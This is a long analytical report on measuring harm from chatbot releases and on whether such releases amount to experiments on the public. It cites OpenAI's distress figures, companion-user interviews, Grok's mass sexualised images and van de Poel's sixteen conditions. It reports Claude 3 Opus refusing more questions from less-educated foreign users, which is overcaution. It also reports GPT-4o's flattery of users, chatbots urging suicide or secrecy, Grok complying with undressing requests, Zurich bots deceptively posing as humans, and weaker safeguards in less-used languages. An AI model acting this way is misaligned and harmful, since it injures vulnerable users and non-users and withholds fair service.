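In October 2025, OpenAI released some of its data on distressed users. Alongside the results for its updated GPT-5, it estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. It did not give a total number of users, but Altman had said earlier that month that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

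| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per million users | At 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show more than one of these signs. Each row covers a single week, and people move in and out of crisis, so the number of people who show these signs over a year must be higher.

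These are counts of people who wrote something worrying to a chatbot. They measure exposure, and many of these people were surely in distress before they opened ChatGPT. The number of people harmed would be

people exposed × share who received a bad reply × share of those whom the reply left worse off.

OpenAI estimated only the first of these. On the second, it reported that the October update had cut unwanted replies in real conversations about suicide or psychosis by about 65 percent, but it did not give the rate before or after the update. Its scores on deliberately hard test cases can't provide those rates. Measuring the third would require following people after they close the chat.

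Even the first number is uncertain. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 other people. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to catch most real cases, and it warned that its estimates might change materially. Such a detector also misses people who are in danger but never write about it.

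Researchers outside the company have to rely on people who come forward. Moore, Lin and Ong (2026), in *Canada Policy Testimony*, told a Canadian Senate committee that they had analysed thousands of pages of chat logs from people who reported psychological harm. Almost all the participants had come to believe that their chatbot was conscious, had a personality or had extraordinary abilities. Only a few dozen people had contacted the researchers, who guessed that hundreds or thousands were having such experiences. That guess is far below the figure of 560,000 ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis each week. If both numbers are anywhere near right, most of those users are not in the kind of spiral these researchers study, but Moore and colleagues stressed that nobody can know how common the harm is without an independent look at a broad sample of conversations.

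### Companion users and children

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews from November 2025 with 20 adults who used a chatbot as a friend or partner. The participants came from Reddit communities for AI companionship and had used companions for between four months and five years. Some had dedicated apps such as Replika or Nomi.AI, while others had made a companion out of ChatGPT or another general chatbot.

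The most widespread harm they described was sexual or violent content they had not asked for. One participant was using a companion to work through emotions when it became persistently sexual. Neither customer support nor tricks from user forums stopped it, and the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning.

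A few participants described what happened when users complained. The participant whose companion had turned sexual said that the lead developer told people on the company's forum that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and that the company deleted critical posts and blocked those who kept asking. A Replika user got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the app's rules. Another participant had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for more than a month. Eom and colleagues didn't interview the companies, and a study of 20 volunteers can't show how often this happens. But when a developer responds to a report by blaming the user, it also loses the information it would need to fix the problem.

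Patches also hurt some of these users. The participant who complained to OpenAI had been talking about feelings when ChatGPT switched to a safety mode, with a different tone and a blue badge under the reply. The switch felt "like a punishment". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one participant felt that a companion was "being ripped out of my arms". Replacing GPT-4o, which had flattered people, probably protected some users but caused others grief, and these may have been very different groups of people.

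The sample leaves out people who quit after severe harm, and it excludes anyone under 18. It probably also misses people too ashamed to talk. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion, deleted it within two hours because of the abuse, and reported receiving death threats.

Evidence of harm to children comes mostly from lawsuits and from adults posing as children. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) gathers many examples. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users create and chat with invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. Another suit accused the company of exposing an 11-year-old girl to sexual content. Journalists found dozens of characters on the site that promoted anorexia to teenagers. A psychiatrist posing as a desperate 14-year-old tried ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself.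 No child was hurt in that test, and it doesn't show how many children have read such replies. Children rarely write to a company's support desk, and their parents may see the conversations only after a child has been seriously harmed.

### Grok's images of women and children

Non-users had the least say of anyone in the case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, Musk's social network, people can tag Grok in a public conversation and it replies there. In December 2025 xAI enabled it to edit pictures. Anyone could now reply to a woman's photograph with a single public post asking Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Previously, as *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out, people who wanted such pictures had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere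 else.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Only 6 percent of all the images showed a recognisable public figure. A manual check found 30 images of girls, some very young, in minimal clothing. In most of these cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users had then asked Grok for sexual or degrading versions.

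Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Using two AI models and a manual check of a selection, the reporters conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised. Grok made 4.6 million images in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the Center estimated that about three million were sexualised. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on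 101 such images in the sample, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The number of people in these pictures is unknown. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, three million images would show around 265,000 people. The real number may well be higher, since Grok's users could pick anyone whose photograph they saw online. On the other hand, the Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and some people may have asked for pictures of themselves.

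xAI took more than a week to restrict the feature. By 3 January Grok's own account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. Journalists who asked about the problem at first got only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the volume. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, even for those who paid. DW quotes a further measure in the same statement, a block on generating such images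 from scratch that applies only in places where they are illegal.

About a week after the changes, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private.

Fontana and colleagues then collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could check 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person shown. This share isn't comparable with the earlier 65 percent, which covers anyone in revealing clothing, whatever the request, so the effect of the January changes remains uncertain. About 5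 percent of the requests involved swimwear, while more than half involved a sexualised outfit of some sort. This would be consistent with a patch that targeted bikinis and users who then asked for something else. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so closing their accounts might have prevented many of them, at least until they opened new ones.

About 81 percent of the people targeted in these later images appeared to be women. The software that sorted people into private and public roles classified 23 percent of the targets as private individuals, but it was right only about half the time. Famous targets included Donald Trump and Musk himself.

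A woman who finds such a picture has few good ways to get it removed. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which other researchers reported images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an investigation that had found explicit material still on the Grok platform.

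xAI did not need a public release to learn that people would misuse the feature in this way, since apps that undress people in photographs already existed. X's annual risk reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess such dangers, never mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were missing by choice, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. That is a critic's judgement, and the European Commission has not finished its own investigation, but the facts she lists make it hard to describe the harm as the price of a discovery.

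Sexualized images have led to lawsuits in several courts. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). A group of women has brought a proposed class action in California, and a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In London, the member of parliament Jess Asato is seeking damages and an order that would force xAI to stop Grok from making such images of her. Users made them after she publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

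Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that the plaintiff in another lawsuit claims xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training. If so, images made of victims would help train the next model to make more of them. No court has ruled on the claim.

### The workers who label harmful material

The people who label such images for safety filters have to look at them, and so did Fontana and colleagues, on a small scale. Their software flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person checked them all so that fewer people would have to see the pictures. Three of the researchers had agreed substantially but far from perfectly on a trial sample, so using a single reviewer made the results somewhat less reliable.

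Commercial labelling exposes many more people to disturbing material, and for much longer. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and OpenAI used their labels to build a detector of toxic content for ChatGPT. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions of a scene he had read. They could see counsellors, but found the sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

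Court records from Nairobi document more cases in closely related work. Former Facebook moderators employed by Sama sued both companies. According to medical evidence in the case, reported by *The Guardian* in December 2024, a psychiatrist examined 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in every one, with severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81 percent. The claimants had volunteered for assessment, so the rate among all moderators is probably lower. They had also reviewed posts and videos, which may be worse than reading text. Even so, the link between the work and the injury is easier to establish here than for chatbot users, because an employer knows what each worker had to look at and for how long.

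The harm from labelling also differs from the other harms in its timing. Workers see the worst material to keep it from reaching users, and they may never use the finished product.

### People the models serve less well

Some people may face a higher risk because the model works less well for them. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with unsafe questions in many languages. The models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in widely used ones, even when the person asking was not trying to get around the safeguards. A developer that writes its safety examples mostly in English can expect a similar gap.

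In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each with a short invented biography of the person asking. Accuracy on the same questions fell when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and fell most when it described someone with both. One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less-educated foreign user, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

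Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and the gaps may have narrowed. Invented biographies are also cruder than real conversations, in which a model has to infer someone's education from how they write. A wrong answer about science only sometimes harms the person who receives it. The two studies support the narrower claim that the same product can be less safe for some users than for others, in ways an average score would hide.

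### Why the reported cases mislead

Counting entries in incident databases is a poor way to count the people harmed, because entries vary widely in how much harm they cover. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single incident monitor entry covering about three million images, while a single death can also have its own entry. Counting entries by type of victim would measure how editors and software group the news.

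The cases that get reported are also unusual. A newspaper will cover a suicide when there is a saved chat history and a family willing to speak, but not a bad month in which someone stopped seeing friends. The review in Psychiatric Times, which searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism for terms such as "mental health harms from chatbots", describes its results as "necessarily anecdotal". Such a search is useful for showing that a kind of harm exists, but it will not find people whom chatbots helped.

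Calculating a rate of harm also requires a denominator, such as the number of people exposed to the risk or the number of times they were exposed. Waymo's weekly mileage served this purpose for its cars, but no outsider has the equivalent for chatbots. If 30 teenagers and 60 adults appear in news reports, the risk to teenagers could be higher or lower than the risk to adults, depending on how many of each use the product and how often reporters write about each group.

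Underreporting is probably worst where the harm is private or shameful, or where the victim doesn't know about it. A woman may never see an altered picture of herself, and a person with a delusion doesn't think there is anything to report.

### Harm compared with what

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. Even a perfect record of bad outcomes among chatbot users would therefore not measure the harm that chatbots do.

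His main example is a study in *Science* which found that chatbots affirm people's behaviour 49 percent more often than humans do. The humans were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In the accompanying experiments, people discussed a real conflict with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one, which in one case was instructed to treat their behaviour as morally unacceptable. Those who got the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right. But most people discuss their conflicts with a spouse or friend rather than a hostile chatbot, and the spouse or friend may flatter them just as much as the flattering chatbot.

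A chatbot's measured effect on loneliness depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with time spent with friends. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental-health treatment, found clear improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders after four weeks. But its control group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse.

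Tappin's argument is right about cause and effect, and it is a fair objection to anyone who treats the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate as victims. Some of them had nobody else to talk to at the time. But a net effect does not show who was hurt. Suppose 100 people in a large group would harm themselves if there were no chatbots. A chatbot talks 20 of them out of it and pushes eight others into it, so the total falls to 88. A good study would show 12 fewer cases, a benefit on average, but could not distinguish this from a world in which the chatbot helped 12 people and hurt nobody. The eight are still worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. Their families may find the chat logs and sue, while the 20 have no particular reason to tell anyone.

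The right alternative to compare a chatbot with also depends on the decision. A government considering a ban should compare chatbots with no chatbots. A company deciding whether to release a model now should usually compare that with releasing the same model a few months later, after more testing, or with keeping the older model people already have. A chatbot could do much more good than harm and still injure people whom more testing would have protected.

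The comparison is much simpler for Grok, because the women in the images were not using it as a substitute for anything and got no benefit from the feature to offset the harm. The number of images rose fourteenfold in nine days. Some of the people who made them might have used another tool, but few could have posted the result directly into the woman's own conversation.

### Whether harm falls on the vulnerable

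People often say that AI harms the vulnerable most. As a claim about rates, this means that people in a vulnerable group are more likely to be harmed than people outside it. The group has to be defined beforehand, because the claim would be true by definition if "vulnerable" just meant that someone turned out to be easy to harm.

On that reading, there is good evidence of harm to women in sexualised images. Women are about half the population but four-fifths of the targets in both samples of Grok's output, collected months apart. There is also good evidence of harm to labellers, who were badly paid and did the work because they needed the income. There is good evidence that older models gave worse service to speakers of less-used languages and less-educated users, but less evidence of injury.

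The claim that harm falls mainly on vulnerable people is weakest for mental health, where people make it most confidently. A chatbot that agrees with everything is probably more dangerous to someone with psychosis. But Psychiatric Times also describes a man with no history of mental illness whom a chatbot persuaded that he was living in a simulation, and all the harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied were adults. Moore and colleagues concluded that rules should protect everyone, not only minors. A company that looks for danger only among teenagers and people with a diagnosis will miss users like these.

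OpenAI could test the claim, at least roughly, since it already tries to predict which users are under 18 and knows what language they write in. It published its October estimates without breaking them down by age, sex, country or language.

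## Whether releasing an AI system is an experiment on the public

A company that releases a system partly to find out how it fails is experimenting on the people who use it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Philosophers of technology define the idea more exactly, calling the introduction of a new technology a *social experiment* when nobody can learn its effects on society any other way. If a chatbot release is an experiment in this sense, some of the rules that protect people in medical research may also apply to it.

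### The control dilemma

Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They thought the people exposed should give informed consent, as patients do in a drug trial. In 1994 Krohn and Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments", mainly because the risks of new technologies are hard to predict. Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) drew on both to work out the conditions under which such experiments are acceptable.

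He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks readily. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in one respect and familiar in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have no experience of storing the waste for the 10,000 years it may need.

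The idea is meant to answer the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, its makers can still change it easily, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time people know, they depend on it so much that it is hard to change. OpenAI faced a small version of this dilemma with GPT-4o. When the company launched the model in 2024, it could have given the model almost any personality, but it didn't know how many people would confide in it. By August 2025 OpenAI knew much more, but when it replaced the model, some users felt they were losing a companion.

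Most approaches to the dilemma try to improve prediction. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and thrilling scenarios distract people from more likely problems. His example of such a scenario is "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanorobots that eats the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, considers it unlikely.

One approach is to introduce a technology in small steps, watch what happens and correct it. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended this for social reform in general, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom called it "muddling through". OpenAI's case for iterative deployment follows the same reasoning, including the claim that nobody can foresee in a laboratory how people will use a system. But Popper wanted experiments confined to a limited part of society, and an update to ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people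 within days.

### Sixteen conditions from medical ethics

Van de Poel considered informed consent too strict a test for risks that fall on whole populations, so he went back to the broader principles behind it. Bioethicists commonly use four principles: non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (letting people make their own choices) and justice (sharing burdens fairly, protecting the vulnerable and following fair procedures).

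He then went article by article through three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research in the United States. He labelled each obligation with the principle that justified it. Almost all the obligations fitted a principle, but a couple of articles were about who is responsible for what, so he gave those their own label. Finally, he grouped similar obligations and considered whether each still made sense for a new technology.

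Some of van de Poel's conditions come almost unchanged from codes of medical research. The Nuremberg Code allows an experiment only if there is no other way to get the knowledge, and this became condition 1. He adapted others to technology. Nobody can promise that a technology with unknown effects will cause no death or disabling injury, so he requires only that its makers contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. Medical codes call for qualified experimenters, but engineers, companies and governments may each run part of a technological experiment, so he requires a clear division of responsibility. He drew on Popper, Collingridge and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for conditions 5 to 7, which cover scaling, flexibility and resilience.

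| | Condition | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No other reasonable means of learning about risks and benefits remain | Non-maleficence |
| 2 | Someone monitors data and risks, with attention to privacy | Non-maleficence |
| 3 | Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to | Non-maleficence |
| 4 | They contain risks as far as reasonably possible | Non-maleficence |
| 5 | They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more | Non-maleficence |
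| 6 | The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in to the technology | Non-maleficence |
| 7 | The experiment does not undermine resilience | Non-maleficence |
| 8 | It is reasonable to expect social benefits | Beneficence |
| 9 | Responsibilities for running, monitoring, adapting and stopping it are clear | Beneficence, responsibility |
| 10 | Subjects have information about the experiment | Autonomy |
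| 11 | Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Autonomy |
| 12 | Subjects can influence how it starts, runs and ends | Autonomy |
| 13 | Subjects can withdraw | Autonomy |
| 14 | Vulnerable subjects stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly | Justice |
| 15 | The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair | Justice |
| 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, brings compensation | Justice |

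All three codes require an experiment's expected benefits to justify its risks. Van de Poel dropped this requirement because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh the two. His condition 8 requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, so an AI developer could satisfy it with a product that does more harm than good.

Van de Poel treats each condition on his list as an obligation unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. A release that fails to meet a condition may therefore still be justified, but the people responsible owe the public an explanation of the overriding reason.

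### A chatbot release and the first nine conditions

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful case to check against conditions 1 to 9, because both OpenAI and its employees have described the release.

OpenAI clearly met condition 8, which requires a reasonable expectation of social benefits, because so many people already used the model for work and study.

It did not meet condition 1, because it released the update without testing for sycophancy, even though such tests already existed. The condition is easier to meet for questions about society at large, such as how many people would come to confide in a chatbot, since no laboratory could have answered them.

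OpenAI partly met the condition on monitoring. It noticed the flattery within days, but it was not yet looking for users in distress, and non-users had no account from which to report harm. Better monitoring conflicts with the same condition's privacy requirement, since a company can't find people in crisis without examining what they write in private.

The condition on stopping requires a developer to be both able and willing to stop. OpenAI could roll the update back in about a day, but it was unwilling to give up the late-March version, which was also too flattering. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot meet this condition.

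OpenAI again only partly met the conditions of containment and scaling. ChatGPT had filters but not yet parental controls. The A/B test exposed only a small share of users at first, but OpenAI had not designed it to detect harm, and the full rollout then took two days. The company had been far more careful with the private beta of GPT-3 in 2020, so a commercial developer can evidently meet both conditions when it wants to.

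OpenAI met condition 6 only in part. The technical set-up was flexible, since OpenAI could switch models on its own servers, but lock-in is harder to avoid once people are attached to a particular model or have built a business on it.

Resilience, in Wildavsky's sense, is the capacity to cope with risks that nobody foresaw. For someone in a crisis, much of that capacity comes from friends and family, and Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT urged him to hide his intentions from those close to him. The study of 981 volunteers also linked heavy use with worse social outcomes but did not establish which caused the other. The evidence is too thin to say whether ChatGPT meets condition 7, which concerns resilience.

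Responsibility was clear within ChatGPT because OpenAI ran the release, monitored it, judged the results and ended it. This meets condition 9, even though OpenAI also earned the revenue. When another firm builds a product on the same model, each company may assume the other is watching for harm, so the condition is at best partly met.

### Adapting the conditions to schools

Van de Poel expected others to refine his conditions for particular technologies, and he has since helped do this for AI in education. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) reduces his sixteen conditions to four procedures: testing in stages, looking for side effects, explaining beforehand why the product should work, and democratic oversight. How strictly these apply depends on how much the teacher hands over to the software,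 measured on a six-level scale.

From level 4, where the teacher leaves some of the oversight to the software, a product must go through a prototype trial, a field experiment and then a second field experiment with a representative sample. Researchers must also ask pupils and teachers about problems instead of waiting for reports. At level 6, where the teacher has no oversight, the researchers' ethics committee must refer the decision to a public committee, most likely a national one.

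A teenager who uses a chatbot alone for homework has no teacher overseeing that use. By this measure, the April update would have needed a public committee's approval, but it went from a trial on some users to everyone without that approval.

The scheme requires researchers to state in advance how a product is supposed to help, which is hard to do for a general chatbot because it has no single purpose. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that a study of one use may overlook others, and they have not yet tried the procedures on real cases. They think companies should follow the same ethical standards for human subjects as universities do. To bring that about, they look to regulators, cooperation with the industry, and schools that refuse to buy products without good evidence.

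### Whether "experiment" is the right word

In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the thing under study, sets the conditions and decides when to stop. A technology in use is part of a system that includes the people who operate it and the laws and businesses around it. No one stands outside this system, and the people in it act for their own reasons. Stopping may not restore what was there before. A developer that keeps redesigning the product also keeps changing what it is studying, so a result may not describe any single version. If releasing a technology differs this much from a scientific experiment, there is reason to be cautious about applying the ethics of scientific experiments to it.

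Van de Poel largely accepts the description. He agrees that a new technology usually has no identifiable experimenter and that society learns from it by trial and error, not by testing hypotheses. His list therefore has a condition about dividing responsibility in place of the medical codes' condition about qualified experimenters.

The objection is also weaker for a chatbot than for something like an electricity grid. OpenAI can change the model for everyone overnight, or randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results. But it cannot control what users do with the answers, and because the April update combined many changes, OpenAI could afterwards say only what it believed had gone wrong.

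The related complaint that product launches have no control group is often wrong about updates, since an A/B test includes one. Chatbots as a whole did arrive without one, which is one reason nobody can say how much harm they have done on balance. But without a control group, people learn less from a release while users face the same risk, which is hardly a reason to apply weaker rules.

Some companies release products to make money, with no intention of learning anything, and calling such a release an experiment makes it sound better than it is. xAI's image-editing feature may be an example. Van de Poel answers that such a release is still an experiment in fact, and that his conditions are meant to turn it into a deliberate and responsible one. OpenAI is badly placed to deny that its releases are experiments, because it defends them on the ground that it learns from them.

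Van de Poel uses experience with a technology to decide whether releasing it counts as an experiment. Experience is a matter of degree, and he admits that the line is hard to draw. Chatbot companies have had years of experience with people who want help with an essay, but none with adults who have had an artificial companion since childhood. Even if a new toaster counted as an experiment, it would raise few questions of this kind, and its maker would have to do little to meet the conditions.

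### The Facebook and Zurich experiments

If releases are experiments, companies run them under much looser rules than universities do. Two scandals show the difference.

Facebook randomly assigned about 700,000 users to see slightly more positive language in their feeds for a week, slightly more negative language, or no change, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. The company wanted to find out whether emotions spread from one user to another. The results caused an outcry when they came out in 2014. The users had not known about the study or agreed to it. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, explains how the study escaped ethical review. Facebook did not have to seek a review. The Cornell University researchers working with the company asked their review board, which decided that no review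 was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data without them.

The other case involved AI directly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran more than 30 automated accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted. Language models guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that some comments could be tailored to them. For each post the system wrote sixteen replies, and a model chose the most promising. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma.

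The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

Some of what the researchers did is routine in business. Advertisers guess people's age and politics to persuade them, and Facebook used software to choose which posts people saw, happy or sad, long before anyone studied the effect. In the same spring as the Zurich scandal, OpenAI tested a more flattering model on some of its users to see how they would respond. The emotional stakes were at least as high as in Facebook's study, but no law required an ethics committee to approve the test.

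The parallel is limited because people who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, whereas the Zurich accounts posed as humans with invented lives. That would have been deceptive no matter who did it. Facebook's study is a better example of a double standard because it made a small change to something the company was already changing all the time.

Mollen finds no convincing reason to hold university researchers to stricter rules than companies. Company research can be dangerous too, as when an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of researcher work on the same streets and websites, and both may be seeking profit, social benefit or knowledge for its own sake. He is less sure whether a scientist's professional role brings special duties. He also warns that the difference in rules encourages evasion, since a university team can leave the sensitive part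 of a study to a company, though he does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing this deliberately.

Treating companies and universities equally could also mean loosening the rules for universities. Mollen prefers stricter rules for companies but leaves the full argument to others, and he concedes that there is little evidence on whether ethical review prevents harm. He shows that the present difference in rules is hard to defend, but not that chatbot companies need review boards.

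### Meyer's reply

Michelle Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argues that critics of company experiments object to the wrong practice. A company that is unsure whether version A or version B is better can give one of them to everybody with few complaints. If it gives each version to half its users and compares the results, people accuse it of experimenting on them, even though every user gets a version that the company could have given to everyone without objection. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, an op-ed she co-wrote, uses Facebook itself as an example. Its launch gave people a new way to share emotional news, and the effects on their moods were unknown.

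*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about a single decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director has the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others that the director hangs a poster of them in every room. A third group read about an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. In the first study, the average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

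The pattern appeared in most of the other stories, including one about the design of self-driving cars, where 11.5 percent of participants objected to one policy, 19 percent to the other and 28 percent to a test comparing the two. Doctors and nurses reacted much as laypeople did. In the four studies where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent made that complaint about a policy applied to everyone, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

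Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose 30 percent of diners can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert would each be objectionable to 30 percent, but a random choice between them would be objectionable to 60 percent, even though none of these diners objects to experiments. The self-driving car figures fit this account, since 11.5 and 19 add up to slightly more than 28. Dietvorst and his colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios and estimated that people rated the experiment no lower than the policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44). They thought the hospital and drug scenarios had other flaws.

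In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. Thirty-seven percent rated the experiment below both policies, which the dessert example can't explain. In four of the five scenarios, all except self-driving cars, the experiment's average rating was also lower than the average for each person's less-liked policy. Across all five scenarios, 44 percent ranked the experiment worst of the three options, but 37 percent ranked it best.

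Later studies still find the aversion, but its strength varies. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, found it in 28 to 57 percent of participants, depending on the scenario, and it was weakest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. They had expected that people might accept a trial more readily when experts clearly didn't yet know the answer. Mazar and colleagues, whose doubts about the original studies are described in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, concluded that the aversion is "neither generalizable nor robust". But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that Mazar's team reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study exactly, and that the team's other studies had changed the scenarios.

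None of these experiments was about chatbots, and the scenario closest to AI gave the weakest support in Heck's study. So they are poor evidence that the public is irrational about AI companies in particular. But Meyer's argument does not depend on the surveys. If it is wrong to try an untested model on 1 percent of users without asking them, it can't be better to give it to all of them without asking. A critic can accept this and demand more of both the trial and the full release. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before imposing an untested policy.

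Meyer also assumes that neither option is objectionable, but some OpenAI staff had objected to the flattering model. OpenAI did run the kind of test she recommends, and the test favoured the worse model because it measured what users liked.

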